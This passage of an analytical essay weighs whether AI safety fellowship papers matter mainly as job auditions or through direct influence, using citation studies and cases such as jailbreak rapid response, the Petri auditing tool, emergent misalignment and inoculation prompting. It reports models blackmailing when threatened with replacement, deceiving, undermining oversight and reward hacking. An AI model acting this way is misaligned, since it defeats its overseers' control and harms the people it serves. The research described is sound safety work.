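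This is a difficulty for the audition model, because an outstanding candidate will probably get an offer with or without one more paper. A paper most improves the chances of somebody near the cutoff, where the next candidate is almost as good. So the increase in the chance of an offer (Δp) is likely to be largest where the benefit of hiring that candidate over the next one (V) is smallest.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* provides estimates of V from 25 people at a meeting of organizations that support effective altruism, a movement that steers money and careers toward causes including AI safety. On average, they valued making a junior hire at $272,222 compared with leaving the job empty, but valued their first choice over their second at only $88,737, which implies that the runner-up would have supplied about two-thirds of the benefit. The figures are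 very rough. Respondents found the questions hard, their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and many of them ran community-building organizations rather than research teams.

Direct influence needs a similar correction. If another team would have published Noor's method three months later, D is only the benefit of having it three months sooner.

### One organization at a time

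Noor's paper may affect several organizations differently, so it helps to fill in the following table separately for each one.

| | This organization hired the author | This organization didn't hire the author |
|---|---|---|
| **It adopted the content** | The paper, the author or the combination may be responsible | The paper had direct influence without the author on the staff |
| **It didn't adopt the content** | The organization gained only the author, perhaps because of the paper | No sign of either effect, though it may be too early to tell |

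Adoption by an organization that didn't hire the author is the clearest evidence of direct influence. Even if Noor works at one lab, a second company's use of her method still goes in the top right cell.

Even when outsiders adopt a fellow's paper, her personal contacts may have contributed. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) surveyed researchers about papers they had cited. A paper's influence on them was most strongly associated with knowing its author personally, followed by hearing about it in a presentation and getting it from a colleague. The survey couldn't fully rule out that differences between respondents explain these associations. But if they hold for safety research, some adoption by outsiders depends on people the fellow met during the program, and a paper with the same content by someone with fewer contacts would have had less influence.

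The audition model predicts that labs will hire researchers without adopting their methods. If a lab hires Noor and never uses her method, it has benefited from her rather than from her findings. But that doesn't show that the paper got her the job. The lab may have relied on her mentor's reference, in which case Δp and the paper's career value are both zero.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a lab didn't adopt something. If the lab uses Noor's method without telling anyone, an evaluator will put the case in the bottom left cell when it belongs in the top left. Such mistakes make the audition model look better supported than it is.

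### When the author brings the method along

In the top left cell, the lab hires Noor and also uses her method, perhaps because she spends her first months there making it work. The lab's use of the method is direct influence, since it comes from the paper's content. It is also part of the difference Noor makes in her job, so entering it under both D and V counts it twice.

Suppose the lab is the only possible user. The table gives its gain compared with hiring the runner-up when there is no paper.

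| | Lab hires the runner-up | Lab hires Noor |
|---|---|---|
| **No paper** | 0 | 10 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 20 |

The paper alone adds 2 units and Noor alone adds 10. The lab gets the other 8 only when it has both, because Noor can adapt the method to its systems and the runner-up can't. The lab would lose 10 of the 20 units without the paper and 18 without Noor. Those losses add up to 28, so crediting the paper and Noor with them would assign more units than there are. Crediting them only with what each adds alone would assign just 12.

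*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article about genes and environment, describes the same difficulty. When two bricklayers build a wall together, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to divide the credit. When one man lays all the bricks and his partner only makes the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar tells us nothing about who contributed more.

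One could split the 8 units equally, which gives the paper 6 and Noor 14. These numbers at least add up to 20, but an equal split is a convention about fairness, which nobody could discover by studying the lab more closely.

The total effect of the paper does have a definite answer. With the paper, Noor has a 50% chance of the job, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. Without it she has a 30% chance, and the expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The paper is therefore worth 8, twice what the simple accounting gives. Writing J for the joint effect and p for her chance of the job once she has the paper, the full accounting is

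value of a paper = D + Δp × V + p × J

which here is 2 + 2 + 4. If the last 4 units count as direct influence, then direct influence beats career value by 6 to 2. If they count as career value, the result is reversed. An evaluator would do better to report them separately.

The best evidence on how large joint effects can be comes from patents. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) looked at how often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring the inventor, and compared this with citations to similar patents by people who hadn't moved. Hiring the inventor was associated with an increase of about 202% in citations (219% in the version published in 2011). The starting rate was very low, and companies went from one citation a year for every 71 of these patents to one for every 25.

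Almost half of the increase in citations came from the recruits building on their own earlier work. When Singh and Agrawal also excluded citations by the recruits' collaborators, everyone else at the company accounted for only a third of the increase. The recruits' share stayed surprisingly high over time, so their colleagues didn't simply take up the ideas and continue without them. If safety research works the same way, much of what a lab gains from a fellow's method after hiring her will depend on her staying.

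In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found that university research affected research at established companies only when it came as an invention or a scientist with a doctorate. Advances in abstract knowledge alone drew little or no response. To test for cause and effect, they used changes in US research budgets that followed from which politicians sat on the relevant congressional subcommittees. The finding suggests that a fellowship paper will often have little effect at a company unless someone brings the work there. However, a paper with working code is closer to an invention, and safety researchers at labs may read more than a typical corporate research department does.

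### Which dates would help

Dates can show whether a paper and its author's hiring had a joint effect, although nobody can separate their contributions. The useful dates are when the fellow released the work, when somebody outside the project first used it, when the lab offered the fellow a job, and when the lab deployed the method.

| Order of events | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The lab uses the method, then makes an offer | The lab didn't need the author on its staff to start using the method |
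| Another organization uses it, then the lab makes an offer and later deploys it | The method works without the author, so the lab might have adopted it anyway |
| The lab makes an offer and later deploys it, and nobody else ever uses it | The author may have been necessary, or the method may suit only this lab |
| The lab makes an offer before the release | The published paper didn't win the job, though a draft may have |

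Even if a lab adopts a fellow's method after hiring them, the hire may not be the cause. Singh and Agrawal found that companies cited their future recruits' patents more than similar patents even before hiring them. Some of these companies may already have been moving into the recruit's area, and would have used more of its ideas without the recruit. Singh and Agrawal therefore compared the change in citations, not just the level after the hire. An evaluator could do the same for a fellow's method by checking whether the lab was also taking up similar methods whose authors it hadn't hired.

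Programs should write these dates down early. *Rethinking Policy Impact literature review* (2022), from the RSE, Scotland's national academy, cites Alan Hughes and Ben Martin's argument that the effects of research tend to grow with time while their causes become harder to identify. An evaluator who waits five years will see more of a paper's influence but may find nobody who remembers why the lab chose the method.

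British universities have faced the same problem in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of their research, which includes case studies of its effects outside academia. The University of York's *Impact in the Research Excellence Framework (REF)* advises staff that evidence is much easier to collect at the time. It also says that York's case studies for the 2021 assessment had to rest on research done at York. A similar rule would help fellowship programs. They could claim the influence of work done during the fellowship, wherever the author went next, and exclude work alumni later did for their employers.

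### From citations to safeguards

Evidence that somebody used a paper varies a lot in strength. The table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, by how hard each would be to explain if the paper's content had made no difference to anyone. A model evaluation here is a test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves.

| Trace | What it is evidence of | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
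| Citation | Another author mentioned the paper | Whether the paper changed anything, and its effect on people who don't publish |
| Replication | Somebody thought the result worth checking | Whether anyone acted on it, and sound results that nobody checked |
| Reuse of code or data | Somebody built on the work | People who rewrote the code themselves, and ideas that need no code |
| Use in a published model evaluation | Testers relied on the method to judge a model | Private tests, and whether the results changed any decision |
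| Use in a deployed safeguard | The content affects a system that people use | Secret safeguards, and whether another method would have worked as well |

The ranking doesn't measure how much good the influence did. Reed and co-authors define evaluating research impact as assessing its significance, reach and attribution. A method used in a deployed safeguard does well on attribution, but the safeguard may prevent very little harm. A paper that persuades a lab to abandon a dangerous plan could do far more good and leave none of these traces.

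Citations are the easiest sign of a paper's influence to count, so programs tend to advertise them. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 9,380 authors in many fields about how much 17,154 of their own references had influenced their research choices. They rated 54% as having a minor influence or less, meaning at most something like an extra sentence in the discussion. A reference with a single citation had a 6.2% chance of having shaped a core part of the citing paper, compared with 20.6% for one with 10,000 citations. Most fellowship papers are new and lightly cited, so a citation to one of them probably indicates less influence than the average citation.

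Other studies use stricter criteria and find even fewer important citations. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) reports that Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni classed 14.6% of 465 citations in language-technology papers as influential. According to *Should Citations be Counted Separately from Each Originating Section* (2019), a study of research on heart disease and diabetes estimated that about 1% of citations were essential to the citing paper. If safety research resembled these other fields, about 5,700, 1,800 or 120 of the 12,300 citations that MATS advertises would be important, depending on the study used.

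A more useful count would include only citations where the later work used something from the earlier one. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), which also covers language technology, labeled 1,969 citations by purpose. In 365 of them the citing paper used the earlier paper's data or methods, and in 22 it extended them. Most of the rest were background. The researchers added some citations to the original random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. Counting how many times the citing paper mentions a reference would take less work, and *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis* reports that this was the best single predictor of the reference's influence.

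Citation counts provide some evidence of a paper's influence. In *What do citation counts measure?*, Bornmann and Daniel (2008) reviewed studies of why people cite and concluded that motives vary, but not so randomly that citations become an unreliable measure of impact, though they considered the studies themselves scarcely reliable. An updated review, also called *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), again found that people cite for both scientific and non-scientific reasons. A fellowship paper with 500 citations has very likely influenced more people than one with five, but the counts can't show whether that influence was more valuable than the author's job.

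An author's job may also affect her citation count. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents how often a paper had been cited, and seeing a low number led them to rate the paper's quality lower. If an author's move to a famous lab similarly raises the standing of her earlier papers, some of their later citations result from her career.

Stronger evidence of a paper's influence takes more work to collect. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost €250 million to assess the quality and impact of a subset of UK research without relying on citations. The economist John Hudson and a co-author examined some of the case studies from that assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), and found that they were mainly narratives, with little hard information and no attempt to compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. A fellowship's success stories about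 its papers are likely to have the same weakness, and fewer people check them.

Nearly all these traces miss unpublished use inside a company, and for safety research this is probably the largest gap. A lab may keep quiet to avoid telling attackers how its safeguards work, or for commercial reasons. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) studied 800,000 corporate publications and found that companies produce less research when rivals use it. Outsiders with access could fill some of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) works toward rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, and an assessor could ask where a safeguard came from while checking whether it works. Until assessors do this, the absence of a trace is much weaker evidence of non-use at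 a frontier lab than at an organization that publishes its code.

### Most papers, or most of the value?

Even with perfect records, people could disagree about the audition model because "mainly" has two meanings. Suppose a program produces 100 papers, each with a career value of 1 unit. Three of them also have direct influence worth 50 units each, and the other 97 have none.

Here, 97 papers benefit only their authors' careers, so the audition model is true of the typical paper. But direct influence totals 150 units across all the papers and career value totals 100, so 60% of the program's value comes from the findings. The program would put that share at risk if it disregarded findings because most papers are auditions.

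An evaluator who traced 20 randomly chosen papers from this program would miss all three influential ones about half the time, and would then report that fellowship papers have no direct influence. If the program publicized only those three, it would give the opposite impression. An honest evaluation would have to look at every paper, at least briefly, and then study in detail the few with strong traces of influence.

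For a fellow choosing a project, the average result matters more than the typical one. A 3% chance of 50 units of value averages 1.5 units, more than the certain career value of 1. This comparison applies only if the fellow's project has the same chance as everyone else's, and a safe project chosen to impress employers may have almost no chance.

The result also depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If the three papers had 30 units of influence each, the direct total would be 90, less than the career total of 100. Career value can also be just as uneven as influence. If one of the 100 papers had a career value of 100, because it got an exceptional person into a job that nobody else could have done nearly as well, the career total would be 199, against a direct total of 150. The audition model would then hold for most of the papers and account for most of the value.

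## Have fellows' papers changed practice on their own?

In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic describes one fellow's jailbreak research as "a key component" of its ASL-3 safeguards. It first switched these on in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, mainly to make it harder to use the model to build biological and similar weapons. If the claim is right, a newcomer's research now protects a widely used product. But Anthropic is reporting on its own program, on a page that recruits for it, so the claim is worth comparing with what the company wrote when it introduced the safeguards.

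### A quick repair for jailbreaks

Anthropic doesn't name the paper in its call, but the method closely matches the one that Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested on six kinds of attack in *Rapid Response*. They looked for ways to repair a filter soon after somebody beats it, instead of trying to build one that nobody could beat. In their approach, a language model writes many variations on an attack, and the developer trains the filter to recognize them.

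After seeing one example of each kind of attack, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. For attacks altered in ways it hadn't seen, the factor was more than 15. It blocked few additional harmless requests. The researchers tested the method on three models from other developers, so these numbers don't show how well it protects Claude.

Anthropic described the role of this research more modestly in 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the paper as "an important part of why we believe rapid remediation is feasible". Rapid remediation (quick repair) is one of seven criteria for the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, and this kind of rapid response is the only measure Anthropic lists under it. But the company uses the word "central" only for a different technology, a set of filters that check the model's inputs and outputs in real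 time. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rapid response as one of six safeguards and says Anthropic can often make such repairs within 1 to 10 days. "Key component" is fair if it means one of several parts that Anthropic needed.

The word "fellow" is harder to justify. The first author, Alwin Peng, started the work at MATS and already had an Anthropic affiliation and email address when the paper came out in November 2024, four months before Anthropic opened its own program. Anthropic seems to be using "fellow" loosely, perhaps for anyone who came to the company through a collaboration with its researchers. MATS lists the paper as the work of a MATS fellow.

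Anthropic hired Peng and adopted the method. Mrinank Sharma, the paper's last author, also worked at Anthropic and was the first author of the research behind the real-time filters. At least two people at the company could therefore have explained the method without a paper. Peng was hired before the paper was published, so the published paper can't have been the reason for the hire, although the unfinished research may have helped.

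### Petri, a tool for auditing models

Petri is an open-source program that tests how AI models behave. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as one where a financial adviser's assistant discovers a plan to sell clients risky investments. One AI model, the auditor, then acts out the scenario with the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents files and tools, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception and cooperation with harmful requests.

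*Petri* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the tool, describes running it on 14 leading models with 111 scenarios. The tests brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other bad behavior. Anthropic also used Petri to rebuild an experiment in about 15 minutes, when the original had taken more than an afternoon to set up.

The announcement credits both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, but Anthropic later mentioned only its own program. The company says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

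The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also used Petri. It ran an early version on Sonnet 4.5 before the public release, and according to Anthropic, it later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. This is much better evidence of direct influence than Anthropic's own use, because AISI didn't run the fellowship. Still, AISI received the early version while it was testing an Anthropic model, so it didn't find the tool independently.

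Anthropic would probably have had a tool like Petri without the fellowships. It had already spent about a year building automated auditors, and had used them to assess Claude 4 and in a joint exercise with OpenAI. Petri's release gave other people a version they could run and change. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that Petri would be independent of any lab. Its future use therefore depends less on where its authors work.

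Petri's influence also came through software that others could run, rather than through a result they had to read and apply. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that companies respond more to inventions than to abstract knowledge.

### Results with few known users

Anthropic says the fellows' open-source circuit-tracing software has enabled researchers to annotate a map of a supported model's internal steps, change the strength of a feature inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic names no lab or institute that has made a decision because of the maps. Some people unconnected to the fellows have very likely used the code, but use in research is a weaker result than AISI's adoption of Petri.

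Subliminal learning is a finding rather than a tool. Fellows took a "teacher" model that liked owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to like owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the fellows rigorously filtered the data, but only when both models were built on the same base model.

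This finding could matter a lot to a company that trains new models on the output of older ones. It suggests that removing harmful text isn't enough, and that using a teacher model built on a different base model might be safer. But a company that changed its training because of this would have little reason to announce it. Anthropic describes the result without mentioning any change in practice, so the project's influence could be large or close to zero.

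A third project did lead to more research at Anthropic. Fellows put 16 leading models in charge of email accounts at invented companies, then threatened to replace the models or gave them conflicting goals. Models from several labs took harmful actions, including blackmail. Anthropic later investigated why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in this scenario. The company considered whether some of the model's training had accidentally encouraged the behavior and whether its safety training had gaps. This counts as direct influence because the result changed what other researchers worked on, but those researchers worked for the organization that hosted the fellows.

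### From a strange result to a way of training models

The clearest case from an independent program is a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and six other researchers. They trained a model to give users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model then unexpectedly misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, where its responses included claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. MATS lists the paper among its own, with Tan as the fellow. The last author, usually the senior researcher on a project, was Owain Evans, who leads the research nonprofit Truthful AI.

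Other researchers have adopted the original paper's test questions as well as the name. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used eight open-ended questions from the original paper as its standard test of misalignment. Holmes works at AISI. The experiments would have needed a different test if the original paper hadn't existed, so this is stronger evidence of influence than an ordinary citation.

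The paper also contained a clue about prevention. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model didn't become misaligned. Apparently it mattered whether the user had requested the bad behavior.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned a closely related idea into a method called inoculation prompting. Training a model on examples of cheating on programming tests would normally teach it to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to cheat to each training example, so the model learns to cheat when told to and is less likely to learn to cheat by default. The developer then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In four settings, this reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the skills the training was supposed to teach.

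Fellows did much of this work. The first two authors were Anthropic Fellows, the next five were MATS scholars, and the remaining four came from Constellation, Redwood Research and Anthropic. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program both list the inoculation prompting paper as their own, so at least three projects in this section appear in both programs' success stories. Adding up the programs' claims of influence would count these projects twice.

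Anthropic was soon using the method. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, the company says it used inoculation prompting in its "highest-risk settings" and links to the fellows' work. The aim was to limit the damage from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic considered reward hacking the main foreseeable way for a near-future model to develop dangerous goals. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic also used the method as a backup protection in training Claude Mythos Preview.

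Researchers elsewhere have tested inoculation prompting. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two versions of the open model Qwen cheated almost every time when the prompt included an invitation to cheat, and almost never after the researchers removed it. Africa and Holmes found that a user can bring back the bad behavior by typing the same instruction. In one of their tests, 32% of a Qwen model's answers were misaligned when somebody did this. The rate fell to 0.1% when they replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. Their version failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment, and they cite other work in which ordinary inoculation prompting gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

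This is unusually good evidence that people used the content of a fellowship paper. The lab that hosted the fellows applied it to a product, and other researchers reproduced the effect, found a flaw and tried to fix it. Wichers and Ebtekar were still fellows when the paper appeared in October 2025, so if Anthropic later hired them, the research came before the job.

But others might have developed the method without this paper. According to *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the work, two groups published the idea together, and others were exploring similar ones. If the second group would have had the same effect on its own, this paper's direct influence is only the evidence and attention it added. It would be harder to argue that fellowships made no difference, because fellows contributed both to this paper and to the emergent misalignment paper that anticipated it.

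### A smaller program's claim

Smaller independent programs have less evidence that their fellows' papers changed practice. ERA publishes a testimonial from a 2025 fellow who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, a study of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. The fellow told ERA that the program had a "big counterfactual impact" on the project and on how the team spread its results. Advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows had led the fellow to focus on showing the work to people at frontier companies.

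The testimonial gives a plausible account of how a program could increase a paper's influence without changing its findings, since many researchers would post a paper online and move on to the next one. But the fellow describes trying to reach the companies and doesn't mention any that changed their training as a result. ERA also chose which testimonials to publish. Evidence of adoption would require asking the people who received the paper whether they filtered their data differently afterwards.

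### Who used the work

The table includes only uses with a named user, so it leaves out circuit tracing, subliminal learning and *Deep Ignorance*.

| Project | User and purpose | User's connection to the authors | Who reported the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response | Anthropic, to repair safeguards | Employed the first author by November 2024 | Anthropic |
| Petri | Anthropic, to assess new Claude models | Hosted fellows on the project | Anthropic |
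| Petri | AISI, to test models for sabotage | Tested an Anthropic model with an early version | Anthropic |
| Blackmail scenario | Anthropic, as the subject of further research | Hosted the fellows | Anthropic |
| Emergent misalignment | Africa and Holmes, to measure misalignment | None known | The users |
| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic, to train Claude | Hosted the first two authors | Anthropic |
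| Inoculation prompting | Africa and Holmes and the *Countdown-Code* team, in experiments | None known | The users |

In these cases, only Anthropic used a fellow's work to train or protect a model it sells. Everyone else used it for research or testing. Methods may spread mainly through people, as Singh and Agrawal found for patents, or Anthropic may give its fellows projects that suit its own models. Other labs may also use these methods without saying so. The examples come largely from Anthropic's publicity, which naturally features work that Anthropic found useful.

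The audition model doesn't explain these cases well. Anthropic could have hired all of these fellows without using their methods, but it built several of the methods into its work. These cases don't refute the model, because it is about the typical paper and these papers are atypical.

### Two hundred papers and 12,300 citations

MATS claims 12,300 citations for the 200 or so papers its participants have coauthored, or about 60 per paper. A few heavily cited papers could account for much of that average, so it doesn't show that a typical MATS paper is influential. The table assumes there are exactly 200 papers, ten of which have a large share of the citations, and shows the average for the other 190.

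| Share of citations held by the top ten papers | Average for the top ten | Average for the other 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 308 | 49 |
| 50% | 615 | 32 |
| 75% | 923 | 16 |

Citations usually concentrate on a few papers, and older papers have had longer to collect them, so the typical MATS paper probably has far fewer than 60. The public totals don't show how many fewer, but MATS could easily find out because its tracker of alumni papers also records each fellow's citations. It would first have to regroup the data by paper to avoid counting a paper by two fellows twice. The median number of citations, the share of papers with none and the share of citations that went to the top ten papers would all be more informative than the total.

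MATS fellows were also a minority of the coauthors on each of four papers that MATS puts at the top of its research page. They were one of 19 authors on a paper about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one of five on a paper about finding interpretable features inside language models, three of seven on a paper about steering models by changing their internal activity, and one of eight on "Emergent misalignment". Together, fellows hold 6 of the 39 author positions.

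A fellow can contribute much more than an equal share, especially as first author. But if the sycophancy paper had 500 citations (a made-up figure), MATS would count all 500 in its total, whereas dividing the credit equally would give the fellow about 26. MATS makes no false claim by using the full number, but its total of 12,300 doesn't measure what fellows added.

### How to find the rate of adoption

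The cases in this section can't show how often fellowship papers change practice, because they were chosen after somebody had already noticed their success. Rapid response, Petri, emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting all came at least partly from MATS. If MATS counts all four among its 200 or so papers, then as a rough minimum, about 2% of its papers have a documented use beyond ordinary citation. The true share could be higher, perhaps 3% or perhaps 30%.

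An evaluator could better estimate how often fellows' papers change practice by checking a random sample. The sample should come from the complete tracker, because the public research page is presented as a selection of highlighted projects and may omit less impressive ones. It should include only papers at least 18 months old, so that others have had time to use them. Before looking at any paper, the evaluator should write down what counts as adoption, such as someone other than the authors running the code to evaluate a model or changing how they train one.

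Since the most influential papers are rare, it makes sense to examine all of the most cited ones and sample the rest. Suppose 200 papers are old enough. The evaluator studies the 20 with the most citations and a random 60 of the other 180, and finds that people adopted 10 of the top 20 and 3 of the 60. Each paper in the random group stands for three papers, so the estimate is

10 + 3 × 3 = 19 papers, or about 10% of the 200.

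Dividing the 13 adopted papers by the 80 studied gives 16%, which overstates the adoption rate because the study includes all of the highly cited papers but only a third of the others. The sample is also small enough for chance to matter. Three of the 60 less cited papers studied were adopted, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 14% in that group, so the total number of adopted papers, including those not studied, could reasonably be anywhere from 13 to 35.

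For each paper, the evaluator would search later papers, code repositories and system cards (the reports that labs publish about new models). The evaluator would then ask the authors for the names of people who had used the work, and contact those users to confirm it, because authors have a reason to overstate their influence. Users can also say whether they would have done the same thing without the paper. At a day per paper, 80 papers would take one person 16 working weeks. Some users at labs would refuse to answer, and the evaluator should report these cases as unknown rather than as failures.

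Adoption by a lab that hosted or hired an author should be recorded separately. Otherwise a host-run program would look much more influential than an independent one just because its mentors can use a fellow's work themselves. It would also help to trace a similar number of papers by people who weren't fellows, matched by age and subject. If people adopt 10% of the papers in each group, fellowships produce ordinary safety research, which could still be well worth funding.

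### Would the labs have had the ideas anyway?

The researchers who pitch ideas to Anthropic's fellows work at the lab that later uses the results, so even if everything in the table is true, the fellows may not have made much difference. If the mentor already had the idea and the lab already wanted it, the fellow provided only temporary labor.

The cases give this objection some support. Anthropic had promised not to release certain models unless it could repair its safeguards quickly, so it needed a method whether or not Peng wrote a paper. It was building automated auditors well before it released Petri. And two of its researchers co-wrote the inoculation prompting paper, so the idea could have reached the people who train Claude without any fellow's involvement.

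The usual reply is that somebody still had to do the work. A mentor's idea doesn't make anyone safer until someone has written the code and run experiments to find out whether it works, and a lab's own staff have other things to do. Anthropic made a similar argument when it launched the program, saying that supporting technical talent could speed up progress toward its safety priorities and that it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year.

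Both sides can be right, because the value of a fellow's project is different from the value of having the fellow. Suppose a mentor has five ideas, worth 50, 20, 10, 5 and 2 units, and the lab's staff have time for two. Without a fellow, the staff would carry out the best two, worth 70 units. If a fellow takes the best idea, the staff can carry out the second and third, and the lab gets 80 units. The fellow's paper is worth 50, but the lab has gained only 10, the value of the idea it would otherwise have dropped.

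This calculation assumes that the mentor knows which ideas are best. If the mentor couldn't tell them apart at all, an extra project would be worth 17.4 units on average, the mean of the five. Real mentors must be somewhere in between. They can tell a promising project from a hopeless one, but Betley and his coauthors called their result surprising, and a mentor who could reliably predict such results wouldn't need to run the experiments. The more unpredictable research is, the more a lab gains from trying one more idea. But supervising a fellow leaves the mentor less time for other research, which reduces this gain.

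The objection is weaker when the user is outside the lab. Anthropic could have kept its auditing tools to itself, as companies often do, and AISI would have had to build its own or ask for access. Fellows are supposed to produce public work, so their projects are more likely to reach outsiders than the same projects done internally by employees. *Countdown-Code* could test inoculation prompting because a published paper described the method.

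The objection also depends on the mentor working at the lab. Evans didn't work at Anthropic, so no mentor on its staff would have brought it emergent misalignment anyway. Other researchers might have discovered the effect later, but the paper on inoculation prompting came out about seven months after the one on emergent misalignment, which is a reason to think the timing mattered.

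## Is a job at a lab a good outcome?

A paper's career value is Δp × V, where Δp is how much the paper raises its author's chance of being hired and V is the difference she makes once hired. V can be negative. If a paper raises its author's chance of a safety job at a frontier lab by 20 percentage points, and hiring her does 5 units of harm, the paper's career value is −1. A more impressive paper would have had an even lower career value, because it would have made her more likely to get the job.

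Some people think V is negative. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety techniques help labs turn their models into products, and that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers and lobby politicians. If V is negative, the audition model could describe hiring accurately and still be false, because a paper that had no effect would be better than one that got its author a job at a lab.

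A staff member at 80,000 Hours disagreed in the discussion under Ellen's post, saying that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some people. The charity's *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* makes the basic case for lab jobs, that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. In the debate about fellowships, most people accept that safety teams at labs do some good, but they disagree about whether labs are the best place for one more junior researcher.

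### The 2024 exchange

When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which organizations interested them, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, found this striking and suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR (a nonprofit that tests frontier models) or in a new organization. He asked whether the best use of MATS was really "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs".

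He mainly argued that labs need less help with hiring because they are popular and can pay for top technical people far more easily than governments can. He didn't accept the fellows' own interests as an explanation, because MATS chooses the mentors and the fellows. ERA had decided that two-thirds of its fellows would work on governance or technical governance, and he thought MATS should seriously consider shifting in that direction.

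Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and said he was biased, replied that it is extremely important for whoever builds the most advanced AI to have a world-class alignment team. He added that some research needs direct access to frontier models, and that these teams are a good place for people early in their careers to learn engineering. He also thought the fellows' preferences suited their research. In that cohort, 44% of the research was on interpretability, for which he considered Anthropic's team a fantastic option, and only 18% was on model evaluations and demonstrations, the main work of METR and the government institutes. He was skeptical of inexperienced people starting new organizations.

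Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS, said that mentors were in short supply. MATS had approached 25 governance and policy researchers about its next two programs, and had four governance mentors for summer 2024. He also said that only 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on AI capabilities, the work that worried people most.

Some of Nanda's points look weaker now. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that access to models varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. It also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work. A fellow who joins a lab for its team in one area therefore takes the risk that the company will stop funding that area.

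Akash's claim that labs can already hire well has also drawn an objection. In a later discussion, one commenter said that Anthropic struggles to find people who also share its mission, especially for its safety teams. A lab can have thousands of applicants and still be short of people like that.

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd wrote that the number of working safety researchers was growing by only 25% a year, while frontier AI companies had been growing two- or threefold a year. At those rates, the number of researchers would triple in five years and the companies would grow at least 32-fold. A critic replied that growing the field mostly means "shoveling talent into" labs, and that safety researchers there have pressured many others to understate the risks. Kidd agreed that such fast growth at AI companies is bad for the world, but he thinks it is also bad if safety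 research fails to keep up. He wants more people at labs, nonprofits and training programs.

### Adding a person to the field, or moving one

A placement record counts a fellow who takes a job at a lab as one success, whether she would otherwise have left AI safety or worked on it somewhere else. What she would have done otherwise can matter more than how good she is at the job.

Suppose a lab and a government institute each have one opening. The fellow would do work worth 10 units at the lab or 8 at the institute. The lab has many strong applicants, so its second choice would do work worth 9. The institute pays less, and its second choice would do work worth only 3. Neither second choice would find another safety job if the fellow were hired instead.

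| Where the fellow works | Work done in the lab's job | Work done in the institute's job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the field | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| At the lab | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| At the institute | 9 | 8 | 17 |

A program that brings her in from outside the field and places her at the lab adds 1 unit. If she would have joined the institute without the program, the field loses 4 units when the program moves her to the lab, even though she does more there than she would have at the institute.

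The number of people working on safety is the same in every row, because both employers fill their jobs whatever she does. A program increases that number only if an employer would otherwise have left a job empty or never created it.

The table uses Akash's assumptions. On the other side's assumptions, the lab's second choice might be a good engineer who cares little about safety and would do work worth 4 instead of 9. The totals then become 7, 13 and 12, and the lab is the slightly better place for her. So the two sides could settle much of their disagreement by finding out which employers have the weakest second choices and how much a candidate's motives affect the work.

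MATS does seem to bring some people into AI safety from outside the field. It asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without the program, and only eight said mentored alignment research. Many of those who elaborated mentioned coursework, independent research or technical jobs outside safety. But the question covered only that winter, and some fellows might have entered the field the following year without MATS.

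### Research jobs and implementation jobs

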